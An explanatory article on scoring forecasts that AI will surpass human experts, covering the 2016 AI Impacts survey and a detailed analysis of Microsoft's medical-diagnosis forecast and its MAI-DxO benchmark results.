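# Forecasting when AI will surpass human experts in a single field, and how to judge developers' predictions

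## How forecasts for a single field are made and scored

Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will surpass human experts often concern a single field, such as diagnosing illness, reading X-rays, driving, or proving theorems. The forecaster names a field and a date, and others can check the forecast once the date has passed. Forecasters include heads of companies that build AI, academic researchers, professional and amateur forecasters, and traders on betting markets. Some of them stand to gain if others believe their forecasts.

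Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, list polls about machine intelligence going back to 1972, when Donald Michie asked sixty-seven British and American computer scientists how many years remained before computers showed intelligence at an adult human level. Such general forecasts are hard to score. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (language models drafted most of the prose and the researchers checked it), point out that nobody has a track record of forecasting general human-level AI, since it had not arrived when they wrote. Forecasts about single fields are easier to score because the dates given in many of them have passed, and some included probabilities.

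### What "superhuman" can mean

Nobody can score a prediction of "superhuman performance" without first defining the phrase, which *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "a vague term". Under a definition that people can check, an AI system shows superhuman performance in a field when its results are better than those of a stated group of human experts, on stated tasks, under stated conditions. Changing the group, the tasks or the conditions can move the date by years.

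The meaning of a forecast depends partly on which people the AI is compared with. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, proposed a ladder of levels in 2024 that other writers have taken up. In the version in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), a competent system outperforms more than half of people at a task, an expert system more than 90%, a virtuoso system more than 99%, and a superhuman system everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives the same percentages but counts only skilled adults. The difference is enormous in any profession. Most adults cannot read a chest X-ray at all, so a program could outperform 90% of adults at it and still be worse than every radiologist. The two papers also rank AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, differently, as superhuman in *Shaping AI's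 Impact on Billions of Lives* and only as virtuoso in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI*.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets the threshold for artificial superintelligence above the best individual, at the performance of large groups of human experts across nearly every field. It distinguishes this from superhuman skill in a few narrow domains. The choice between individual and group also arises within a single field. A program that outperforms the average doctor may do worse than the best diagnostician in the country, who may do worse than a panel of specialists.

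Whether an AI system counts as better than humans also depends on how human performance is measured. For language benchmarks (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems), *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes the usual practice. A few people, often hired online, answer a random sample of the questions, and the benchmark's builders report either their average score or the score of their majority vote. Sometimes the builders add the score of the researchers who made the dataset, as an upper bound. Voting corrects for individual mistakes, so a program can beat the average but score lower than the majority vote. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects to any single "human" average because it hides wide variation between people and between skills. It also lists the faults that reviewers keep finding in human baselines: small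 convenience samples, different tests for people and programs, and no statement of uncertainty. Such faults have undermined claims before. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined the claims of superhuman language understanding current at the time and found no real evidence for them, or for the opposite claim that people were still ahead.

The tasks may come from a written test, a simulation or the job itself. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, matched or beat people on the American bar exam and several other standard tests. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* explains why this did not mean it could work as a lawyer. People who do well on professional exams tend to be good at the job, but the same need not be true of software. In medicine, too, success on a written case may not mean success with an actor playing a patient or in a real clinic.

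Doctors at work look things up, order more tests and ask colleagues. A study that forbids all of this can still provide some information, but it makes the doctors easier for an AI to outperform. A fair comparison sets in advance what each side may consult and how long it may take.

### Capability, deployment and effect

Suppose a developer predicts that AI will outperform radiologists by 2030. The prediction could be about capability, meaning that a system exists, perhaps only inside the company, that reads scans better than radiologists do. It could be about deployment, meaning that hospitals routinely use such a system. Or it could be about effects on the world, such as patients living longer or hospitals employing fewer radiologists.

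Sarma and colleagues separate these three stages and attribute much apparent disagreement to people confusing them. Computer scientists typically forecast capability and economists typically forecast effect, so "AGI by 2030" (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across most work) and "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right. The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, but it didn't need hospitals to buy it or regulators to approve it. If a forecaster names a field and a year but not a stage, they can later claim they meant whichever stage came true.

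### Where the forecasts come from

Expert surveys are the oldest source of forecasts. Their great strength is that respondents know the technical work, and a large sample shows how widely opinions vary. But knowing a field is a different skill from forecasting it, and answers depend on how questions are worded. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts used two logically equivalent questions to ask machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do a surgeon's job. The full results, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), show that researchers asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% gave a median answer of 30 years away, while those asked for the probability by a fixed year reached 50% only at 50 years.

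Survey forecasts also depend on who answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey in which respondents who had studied in Asia expected AI surgeons about ten years sooner than those who had studied in North America. Müller and Bostrom's survey drew answers from 31% of the people they invited. They remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whatever year they are made.

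In a forecasting tournament, the organisers give everyone the same questions, write resolution criteria for each question (the rule that decides whether a forecast came true), and score the entrants afterwards. Such tournaments identified the superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had superforecasters and specialists answer the same questions, including some about AI. Unlike a survey without scoring, a tournament can show who forecast more accurately, but this takes years, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to technology.

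Prediction platforms and markets accept forecasts continuously. On Metaculus, large numbers of people post probabilities and a formula combines them; on Manifold, people trade on the outcome. Sarma and colleagues credit the platforms with quick reactions to news and a good record on well-specified short-term questions. The platforms are weaker on long-term questions, because few traders want to tie up a stake for decades, and in a market with little trading one rich participant can shift the price. Platforms also need questions that somebody can settle, so "AI surpasses doctors" becomes a score on a particular test, which is usually easier to reach. Readers who see only the headline then mistake the forecast date for an answer to the broader question.

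Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured past trend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled human. According to Sarma and colleagues, the horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace later in that period. Extrapolation uses data anyone can inspect, and it has worked tolerably well in neighbouring areas such as computer chips. It cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and it doesn't help much in a field that lacks a good measure or where developers have begun training systems specifically to do well on the measure.

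Developers, meaning the companies that build AI systems and the people who speak for them, also make forecasts. They know things outsiders do not, such as how an unreleased model performs and what the company will spend next year. They also use their predictions to raise money, hire staff and lobby governments. Independent forecasters, who have no stake in the system in question, lack both the inside knowledge and these incentives. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms with the boldest timelines are often those investing the most, so neither the predictions nor the investments independently confirm the other. A forecast can even help to bring itself about. Gordon Moore said his law on the growth of computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm feared falling behind it. Few developers attach a probability or resolution criteria to their public predictions,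 which makes their record hard to compare with other forecasters'.

### Turning a forecast into a score

When a forecast does come with a probability, the standard measure is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts, with probabilities f and outcomes o, one takes the average:

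Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For example, Anna gives a 10% chance that an AI system will pass a certain medical test by the end of next year, and Ben gives 60%. If the system passes, Anna scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it fails, Anna scores 0.01 and Ben 0.36. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and over many questions forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they actually believe. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, while probabilities picked at random between 0% and 100% score 0.33 on average.

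The outcome of one question is weak evidence of how well Anna or Ben forecasts, since events to which a good forecaster gives 10% do happen one time in ten. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% happen. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell an easy milestone from a hard one, for instance by knowing that a third of all milestones are reached on time and answering 33% every time.

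Many published forecasts give a median year instead of a probability, but "median year" can mean different things. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the year by which there would be an even chance of machines able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040, so half the respondents chose an earlier year and half a later one. The mean was 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000. Both figures exclude the seven people who ticked "never". Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%, which was 2053 for AI surgeons. Neither an AI surgeon in 2040 nor the lack of one in 2060 would prove that forecast wrong, because the averaged curve puts half the probability on each side of 2053. A median year can be graded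 only with the rest of the curve, for instance the years for 10% and 90%.

Any score also needs a simple baseline for comparison. The simplest is a forecast of no change, in which the milestone stays unreached or the number stays where it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the time horizon AI systems would reach by the end of 2026, at an 80% success rate. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, so the no-change forecast was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

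All three groups beat a forecast of "no change" within weeks. The old trend is a harder baseline to beat. If the 80% horizon had doubled every seven months, as the 50% horizon did up to 2025, it would have grown from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. The experts and superforecasters predicted almost exactly what this extrapolation gives. Their expertise deserves credit only for any accuracy it adds beyond the extrapolation.

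### A worked case: the 2016 survey of researchers

The AI Impacts survey of 2016 is the best early example of field-by-field forecasts that were later scored. Between May and June of that year, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to all 1,634 authors at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The questions about single fields covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and each respondent saw four chosen at random. At least 24 people judged each milestone. Some were given probabilities and asked for years, while others were given years and asked for probabilities. The questions concerned only capability, so a task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to.

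The human yardstick varies widely between milestones in the same questionnaire. Respondents had to picture a typical person, a novice, the median employee of a clothing shop, professional game testers, the best players in the world, a team of experts, and an expert with internet access. The table gives ten of the 32 milestones. The dates and probabilities are median answers from AI Impacts, with different respondents in each column. The verdicts come from Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities who scored the survey in February 2023.

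| Milestone | Even chance by | Chance by 2026 | Reached by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Yes |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 2021 | 50% | Yes |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2026 | 65% | Yes |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 50% | Yes |
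| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2020 | 90% | No |
| Beat the best players of StarCraft II | 2021 | 70% | No |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 55% | No |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks in high school | 2023 | 25% | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 5% | No |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 5% | No |

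The forecasts in the essay row conflict. One set of respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing the task by 2023, while another set gave it only a 25% chance by 2026.

Levermore used the answers that gave years for fixed probabilities. Six and a half years had passed, and he subtracted one for the time a laboratory needs to build a system, so he scored forecasts for the first five and a half. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Their calibration also looks respectable. By the counts in his table, none of the 4 milestones given a probability below 10% had happened. Six of the 20 between 10% and 49% had happened, as had 3 of the 7 between 50% and 89% and the only one at 90%.

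The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore calculated that they would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected each milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it 1.5 times sooner. When he shuffled the dates at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest.

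It is indeed slight, because Levermore shuffled only once. The average over every possible shuffle, calculated from his table, is about 0.27, so his 0.31 was an unlucky draw. Roughly one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the researchers' real ordering. A forecast of 28% for each of the 32 milestones, in line with the researchers' expected total, would have scored 0.22. A forecast of "no change", with 0% for everything, would have scored 0.31. The method is slightly harsh on the researchers because Levermore rounded their probabilities down to the nearest one stated. Even so, they seem to have judged the overall pace well but been only marginally better than chance at predicting which milestones would be met.

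AI progressed faster than the forecasters expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. They had estimated an even chance that by 2026 AI would meet each of the milestones for writing Python code, answering open-ended questions and clearly explaining its moves in a game, and it met all three by early 2023. They had also estimated at least an even chance that by 2022 it would meet each of the milestones for StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and quickly learning Atari games, but it met none of them by then.

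Some of these verdicts could have gone the other way. By 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar had outperformed 99.8% of human StarCraft II players, which would make it a virtuoso on the Morris scale, but the question concerned the best players. Levermore first counted that milestone as reached. After readers objected, he changed his mind on it and one other, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21. His 90% range for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. The Angry Birds milestone was most likely missed because no well-funded laboratory cared to try. It is reasonable to ask researchers whether a milestone is "feasible", but their forecasts are very hard to resolve because nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done.

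There is also some reason to suspect luck. When AI Impacts repeated the exercise in 2022, the median answers still gave future dates for several milestones that, by Levermore's judgment, had already happened.

AI systems have met more milestones since the scoring. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks afterwards, and AI systems could soon write high-school essays and translate as well as an untrained bilingual person. The largest errors in the forecasts are in mathematics. Grace and colleagues, combining both kinds of question, had computed a 50% chance that AI would match the best Putnam competitors by around 2050 and produce publishable theorems by around 2060. By December 2026 AI systems could match the best Putnam entrants and had proved long-standing conjectures of the kind top journals publish. It is debatable whether they have met the theorem milestone, because it required AI to come up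 with the theorems as well as prove them, and most of the celebrated proofs settle questions that people had posed.

The ten-year forecasts reached their deadline in mid-2026. The researchers surveyed had given each of the two mathematics milestones a 5% probability, and their highest ten-year probability was 90%, for Angry Birds. Under the Brier score, a 5% forecast receives a penalty of 0.90 if the event happens.

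## Medical diagnosis: Microsoft's two-to-three-year forecast

On 6 November 2025, Microsoft announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, a research group that would build AI far more capable than people in chosen fields, beginning with medical diagnosis. Its leader is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a co-founder of DeepMind. He said Microsoft had a "line of sight to medical superintelligence in the next two to three years", according to Reuters' *Microsoft launches 'superintelligence' team targeting medical diagnosis to start* (2025). Counted from the announcement, that is between November 2027 and November 2028. Unlike the researchers surveyed in 2016, Microsoft gave no probability with its forecast.

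The phrase could mean that Microsoft will have the system by then, or only that its researchers can see how to build one.

### What Suleyman meant by it

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay from the same day, Suleyman (2025) describes superintelligence in general as AI that goes far beyond human performance. For medical superintelligence, however, he expects "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics", together with "highly capable planning and prediction in operational clinical settings".

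"Expert level" means as good as human experts, a lower bar than superhuman. But no human expert covers the full range of diagnostics, so a system that matched cardiologists on heart disease and neurologists on neurological disorders would surpass any single doctor. "Operational clinical settings" means working hospitals and clinics, so a high score in a simulation would not be enough. The essay also promises world-class medical knowledge and treatment everywhere, and Suleyman told Reuters that such AI would lengthen lives by detecting preventable diseases earlier. Those claims concern deployment and effects on health, and it is unclear whether the two-to-three-year forecast covers them.

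He acknowledged one technical hurdle: the project relies on AI that reasons through problems, and this still required breakthroughs. That fits poorly with having a line of sight. In June 2025, two of his colleagues had been more concrete. King and Nori (2025) wrote in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft needed evidence from real clinical environments, suitable governance and regulation, and further tests on everyday illnesses. A more capable model would not provide any of these by itself, and all of them take time.

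Microsoft also had reasons to sound confident. It was hiring researchers from rival laboratories and planned to spend, in Suleyman's words, "a lot of money". Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the company's contract with OpenAI had until then barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. They thought the "superintelligence" label was, for now, "better marketing than science".

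Suleyman has made other dated forecasts, and their wording has shifted. In February 2026 he said that AI would fully automate most tasks that people do at a computer within a year or 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. In December 2026 he said that models would exceed human-level performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge work tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, compares the two statements and calls the newer one slightly roomier. It is also a weaker claim, since a model can outperform people at a task long before employers hand the task over. Neither forecast is about medicine, and neither deadline has passed, but they are a good reason to define the medical forecast precisely before its own deadline arrives.

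### A test that makes the diagnostician ask

Suleyman's main evidence was a system called the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the system and the test they built for it. The paper was a preprint, released before peer review, and Suleyman is one of its fifteen authors.

In most earlier tests of medical AI, the model received the patient's symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results all at once and picked a diagnosis from a list. Doctors rarely start with all that information. They have to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and each answer changes what is worth asking next. Nori and colleagues call this process sequential diagnosis, and they test it with the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench).

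The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes puzzling cases along with their final diagnoses. The researchers took 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 and turned each into an interview. The diagnostician, human or AI, first sees two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman who is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and who has not improved on antibiotics. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

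A language model called the Gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini, supplies the answers. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, but is instructed to release a finding only when the diagnostician makes a request that would produce that finding in a real clinic. For example, it gives the numbers for a complete blood count but not for "blood work", which is too vague. It does not interpret results or give hints.

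Diagnosticians often requested tests that the patient's real doctors had never ordered. At first the Gatekeeper replied that no result was available, but this showed diagnosticians that they were pursuing the wrong line of investigation. The researchers changed the instructions so that the model invents a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians then reviewed 508 of its replies, including both real and invented results. They flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had leaked the diagnosis.

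Another model, OpenAI's o3, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's physicians separately scored 56 diagnoses by the AI system and 56 by human doctors. They disagreed with o3 on five, and thought it was too strict on four of those. To discourage unnecessary testing, the benchmark also adds up the cost of each work-up, counting $300 for a visit plus the price of every test on a large American health system's 2023 list.

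### Five doctors played by one model

MAI-DxO is not a new language model. It is a procedure that makes an existing model play five doctors who discuss the case:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, with probabilities, and revises it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best tell those diseases apart.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.
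- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would give the same information, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After each round of debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests, or commits to a diagnosis if its confidence is above a set threshold.

The probabilities on Dr. Hypothesis's list are meant to follow Bayes' rule. Suppose the list gives disease A 50%, B 30% and C 20%, and a blood test comes back positive in 90% of people with A but only 10% of people with B or C. The chance of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, and A accounts for 0.45 of it. A positive result therefore raises the probability of A from 50% to 90%. A test that comes back positive in 80% of people with any of the three diseases would leave the list unchanged, even if it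 seemed reasonable to order. Nori and colleagues found that o3 on its own tended to order such tests and to stick to its first impression.

One of their examples is a patient who was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests costing $3,431 in total, and gave the wrong diagnosis. In its first round, the panel considered poisons available inside a hospital. It asked about hand sanitizer and confirmed the answer with a blood test, for $795 in all. The later *Science* paper has a similar example, which DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells. A patient kept falling and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone pursued nerve disorders. The panel connected the gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet almost without fruit, measured vitamin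 C and found scurvy. The researchers picked these cases to show the panel at its best, so they illustrate how it works but are little evidence of how often it helps.

### How much the panel added

The preprint reports the following results, with the cost of visits and tests averaged over cases.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
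| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with the panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The models attempted all 304 cases, while the physicians attempted only the 56 most recent, which the developers had kept hidden until the system was final. This difference does not give the AI systems an unfair advantage, because they tended to do better on those 56 than on the whole set. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised those answers.

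The best version of MAI-DxO was 65.6 percentage points ahead of the physicians. OpenAI's o3 was 58.7 points ahead without any panel, about nine-tenths of that lead. Adding the panel to o3 gained 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and combining several panels added another 3.6. The gain with combined panels was significant. Weaker models gained more from the panel, and the average gain across all models was 11 points.

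Suleyman drew a different lesson in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*. He put the gain from orchestration at about 10% and predicted that, as AI models become commodities, "all the value" would come from orchestration and from building it into products. This would suit Microsoft, which had the orchestrator while OpenAI had the model. The table suggests nearly the opposite about accuracy. Yesil (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, a physician's commentary on the *Science* paper, writing that the underlying models "still do the heavy lifting".

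The panel was far better at saving money. With no budget limit, it cut o3's costs by 40% and was slightly more accurate, and with a budget it cut them by 69%. But the most accurate version and the cheaper one are different systems, and Microsoft tended to merge them in its publicity. In his essay, Suleyman mentions the 85% score and then remarks that human doctors "need to order many more expensive tests". The version that scored 85.5% cost $7,184 per case, 2.4 times as much as the doctors. Only the version with a budget cost less than the doctors, by about a fifth, and it scored 79.9%.

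A prediction about medical superintelligence is therefore largely a prediction about general language models. The next general model would probably have raised the score even if Microsoft's medical team had done nothing. This dependence makes the forecast date more plausible, since general models have kept improving quickly, but it also makes Microsoft's "line of sight" less of an insight into medicine than it sounds.

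### Which doctors it outperformed

The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions into the same chat window as the AI systems, took 11.8 minutes per case on average, and could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. Nori and colleagues wrote that Microsoft banned these sources to stop the doctors from finding the published cases online, while King and Nori wrote that the company wanted a fair comparison with "raw human performance".

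The worry about online answers is legitimate, but the ban made the doctors easier to outperform. They also could not refer a baffling patient to a specialist. In *AI vs doctors*, a post on a BMJ blog, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) complained that bold claims that AI was better than doctors were based on research that had not been peer reviewed.

In October 2026, *Science* published a later, peer-reviewed version of the study with an additional human baseline. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO now scored 83% on the same 304 cases. Physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources. On an added set of more typical cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

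| Human baseline | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025: average generalist, no references | 19.9% | 85.5% | 4.3 | 66 |
| 2025: best of the 21 generalists, no references | 41% | 85.5% | 2.1 | 45 |
| 2026: physicians, no references | 22% | 83% | 3.8 | 61 |
| 2026: physicians with references | 36% | 83% | 2.3 | 47 |
| 2026: physicians, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 1.7 | 33 |

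News reports of the *Science* paper differed according to the row they used. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians, while *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), from the news site ummid, gave the larger ratio. Both readings are defensible. Suleyman's essay goes further than either, claiming that human doctors "max out at about 20%" on these cases. The average was 20%, and the best physician in his team's study scored 41%.

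Ratios are a poor way to report such results. A system can be four times as accurate as doctors only on cases that doctors get wrong at least three-quarters of the time. If doctors are right 90% of the time, a perfect system is 1.1 times as accurate. The "four times" figure from 2025 therefore reflects how hard the journal's cases are, since the editors choose them for their difficulty, as much as how good the AI is. The gap in percentage points is more informative. It halves between the first row and the last, and would presumably be smaller still for routine illness in a family doctor's office.

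Even so, the AI is ahead in every row. In the *Science* paper, references raised the doctors' score by 14 points but still left them 47 points behind the AI. This answers the simplest objection to the preprint, that doctors lost only because they had no books.

Neither study included specialists, and Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists. SDBench cannot show whether AI is more accurate than the whole team, because the correct answer to each case is the diagnosis that the patient's doctors eventually established, often after several specialists and many tests. The team therefore scores 100% by definition, and an AI system can at most match its accuracy, though it can do so faster or more cheaply. A test of whether AI outperforms the best human medicine needs patients whose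 diagnosis is still open when both sides begin, or whose doctors got it wrong.

### Other comparisons with physicians

A 2026 study in *Science* supports Microsoft's result. It found that o1, an older OpenAI model, consistently outperformed physicians on a range of difficult reasoning tasks, including real cases from an emergency department. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), epocrates' summary of the study for doctors, suggests that such models may now give good second opinions, especially early on, when little information is available. It advises doctors to treat them as an aid until there are prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the moment the system assesses them.

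This result matters for the forecast because the model had no panel of simulated specialists, which fits the finding that most of the ability comes from the underlying model. The result also comes from real emergency cases, which are less tidy than a journal's teaching cases, where an editor has already decided which details matter.

Google's medical system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) was also tested on the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, but under easier rules. According to Nori and colleagues, AMIE's developers gave the model a summary of each case all at once and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. A model can do well on that test without choosing what to ask or deciding when to stop, and it gets ten chances to name the disease, while MAI-DxO gets one. Scores from the two tests therefore can't be compared, even though the cases come from the same journal.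 A parallel study judged the quality of AMIE's conversation, including empathy, which SDBench doesn't measure.

Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues reported a less favourable result in April 2026. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), current models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at producing a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far. The researchers' overall score covers five areas of clinical reasoning and uses the area of a polygon instead of an average. This penalises a single weak skill more heavily, reflecting how much one would matter in a clinic. On an ordinary five-spoked chart, a model with 90% in four areas and 40% in the fifth fills 63% of the possible area, although its average is 80%.

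The finding is compatible with Microsoft's because SDBench scores only the final diagnosis. A model that gets it right receives full credit even if its earlier list of possible diseases was poor. In a hospital, that earlier list matters a great deal because it determines which dangerous conditions the staff rule out first. MAI-DxO keeps a running list of three diseases, which may partly address the problem, but a symptom such as fever has many more possible causes.

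### Simulated patients and real ones

SDBench is more lifelike than a multiple-choice exam, but its patients are simulated. The Gatekeeper answers in clear clinical language, while real patients forget, exaggerate, misunderstand and sometimes lie. The panel solved the hand-sanitizer case because the simulated patient admitted to drinking it as soon as the panel asked, but a real patient might have denied it.

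The simulation also omits delays and harm to patients. Test results arrive immediately, a biopsy costs money but causes no pain, and no patient gets worse while the panel deliberates. Nori and colleagues list these omissions, along with whether tests are available and whether an insurer will pay for them. The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they had to work by text and couldn't see or touch a patient.

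The preprint's most serious gap is that none of its 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure how often the system finds a disease that is not there. In everyday practice, these false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people who see a doctor about tiredness have a serious illness, and that a system detects nine of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will raise 108 alarms, 99 of them false. Each leads to further tests, some of them risky. A system could score 85% on the journal's cases and still raise this many false alarms, because SDBench does not measure them.

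Microsoft plans to run a prospective study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the company had given no start date. Microsoft is also building a new medical model with the Mayo Clinic, which will be the first to use it, according to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*.

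The Boston study would answer the objection about simulated patients, but it would not by itself show that patients do better with the AI. If the doctors treat everyone according to their own judgment, the study can show whether they or the AI were right more often, but not what would have happened had the hospital followed the AI. Finding that out requires a randomized trial in which only some patients' doctors see the AI's advice.

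### Turning the forecast into a question

Suleyman's forecast still lacks resolution criteria. The 2016 survey is little help as an outside comparison, because it asked when AI could do a surgeon's job, which takes hands as well as judgment. An independent forecaster needs a question about diagnosis itself. The following version stays close to Suleyman's own words, "expert level", "full range" and "operational clinical settings":

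> By 6 November 2028, will researchers have published a prospective study in which an AI system, without a doctor's help, diagnosed patients at least as accurately as specialists did?

The question needs some definitions before anyone could settle it.

The comparison group consists of qualified specialists in the field each patient's complaint belongs to. They have the patient's records and the usual reference works, and they can consult colleagues. Generalists would be a fair comparison if the question were whether AI could improve care where no specialist is available.

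The study takes place in at least two hospitals or clinics and enrols patients in the order they arrive, including those who turn out to be healthy. It covers at least ten specialties to reflect the words "full range".

**Outcome measure.** Three months later, a panel of doctors decides which diagnoses were correct, without knowing whether the AI or a specialist made them. The AI's accuracy must be no more than two percentage points below the specialists', a margin the researchers fix in advance. The AI also must not miss dangerous conditions or raise false alarms more often than the specialists do.

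Publication in a journal or as a preprint by 6 November 2028 counts as a success for the forecast. Publication by 6 November 2027 would meet the earlier end of its two-to-three-year range.

A question about superhuman performance would replace "at least as accurately" with "more accurately". Showing that an AI is more accurate takes a large study. If specialists are correct about 80% of the time and the AI 85%, a study that gave them separate patients would need about 900 for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Studies usually need fewer patients when both assess the same ones, as Microsoft plans to have them do in Boston.

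By December 2026 the studies described above had met some parts of the forecast and left others open.

| Part of the forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More accurate than generalists with references on hard published cases | Met in simulation: 83% against 36% |
| More accurate than physicians on typical emergency cases | Met in simulation: 80% against 47% |
| More accurate than physicians on real emergency cases | Met by o1, with prospective studies still to come |
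| At least as accurate as specialists or hospital teams | Open: the *Science* study of MAI-DxO compared it only with individual physicians |
| No more false alarms than doctors | Open: the 2025 cases included no healthy patients |
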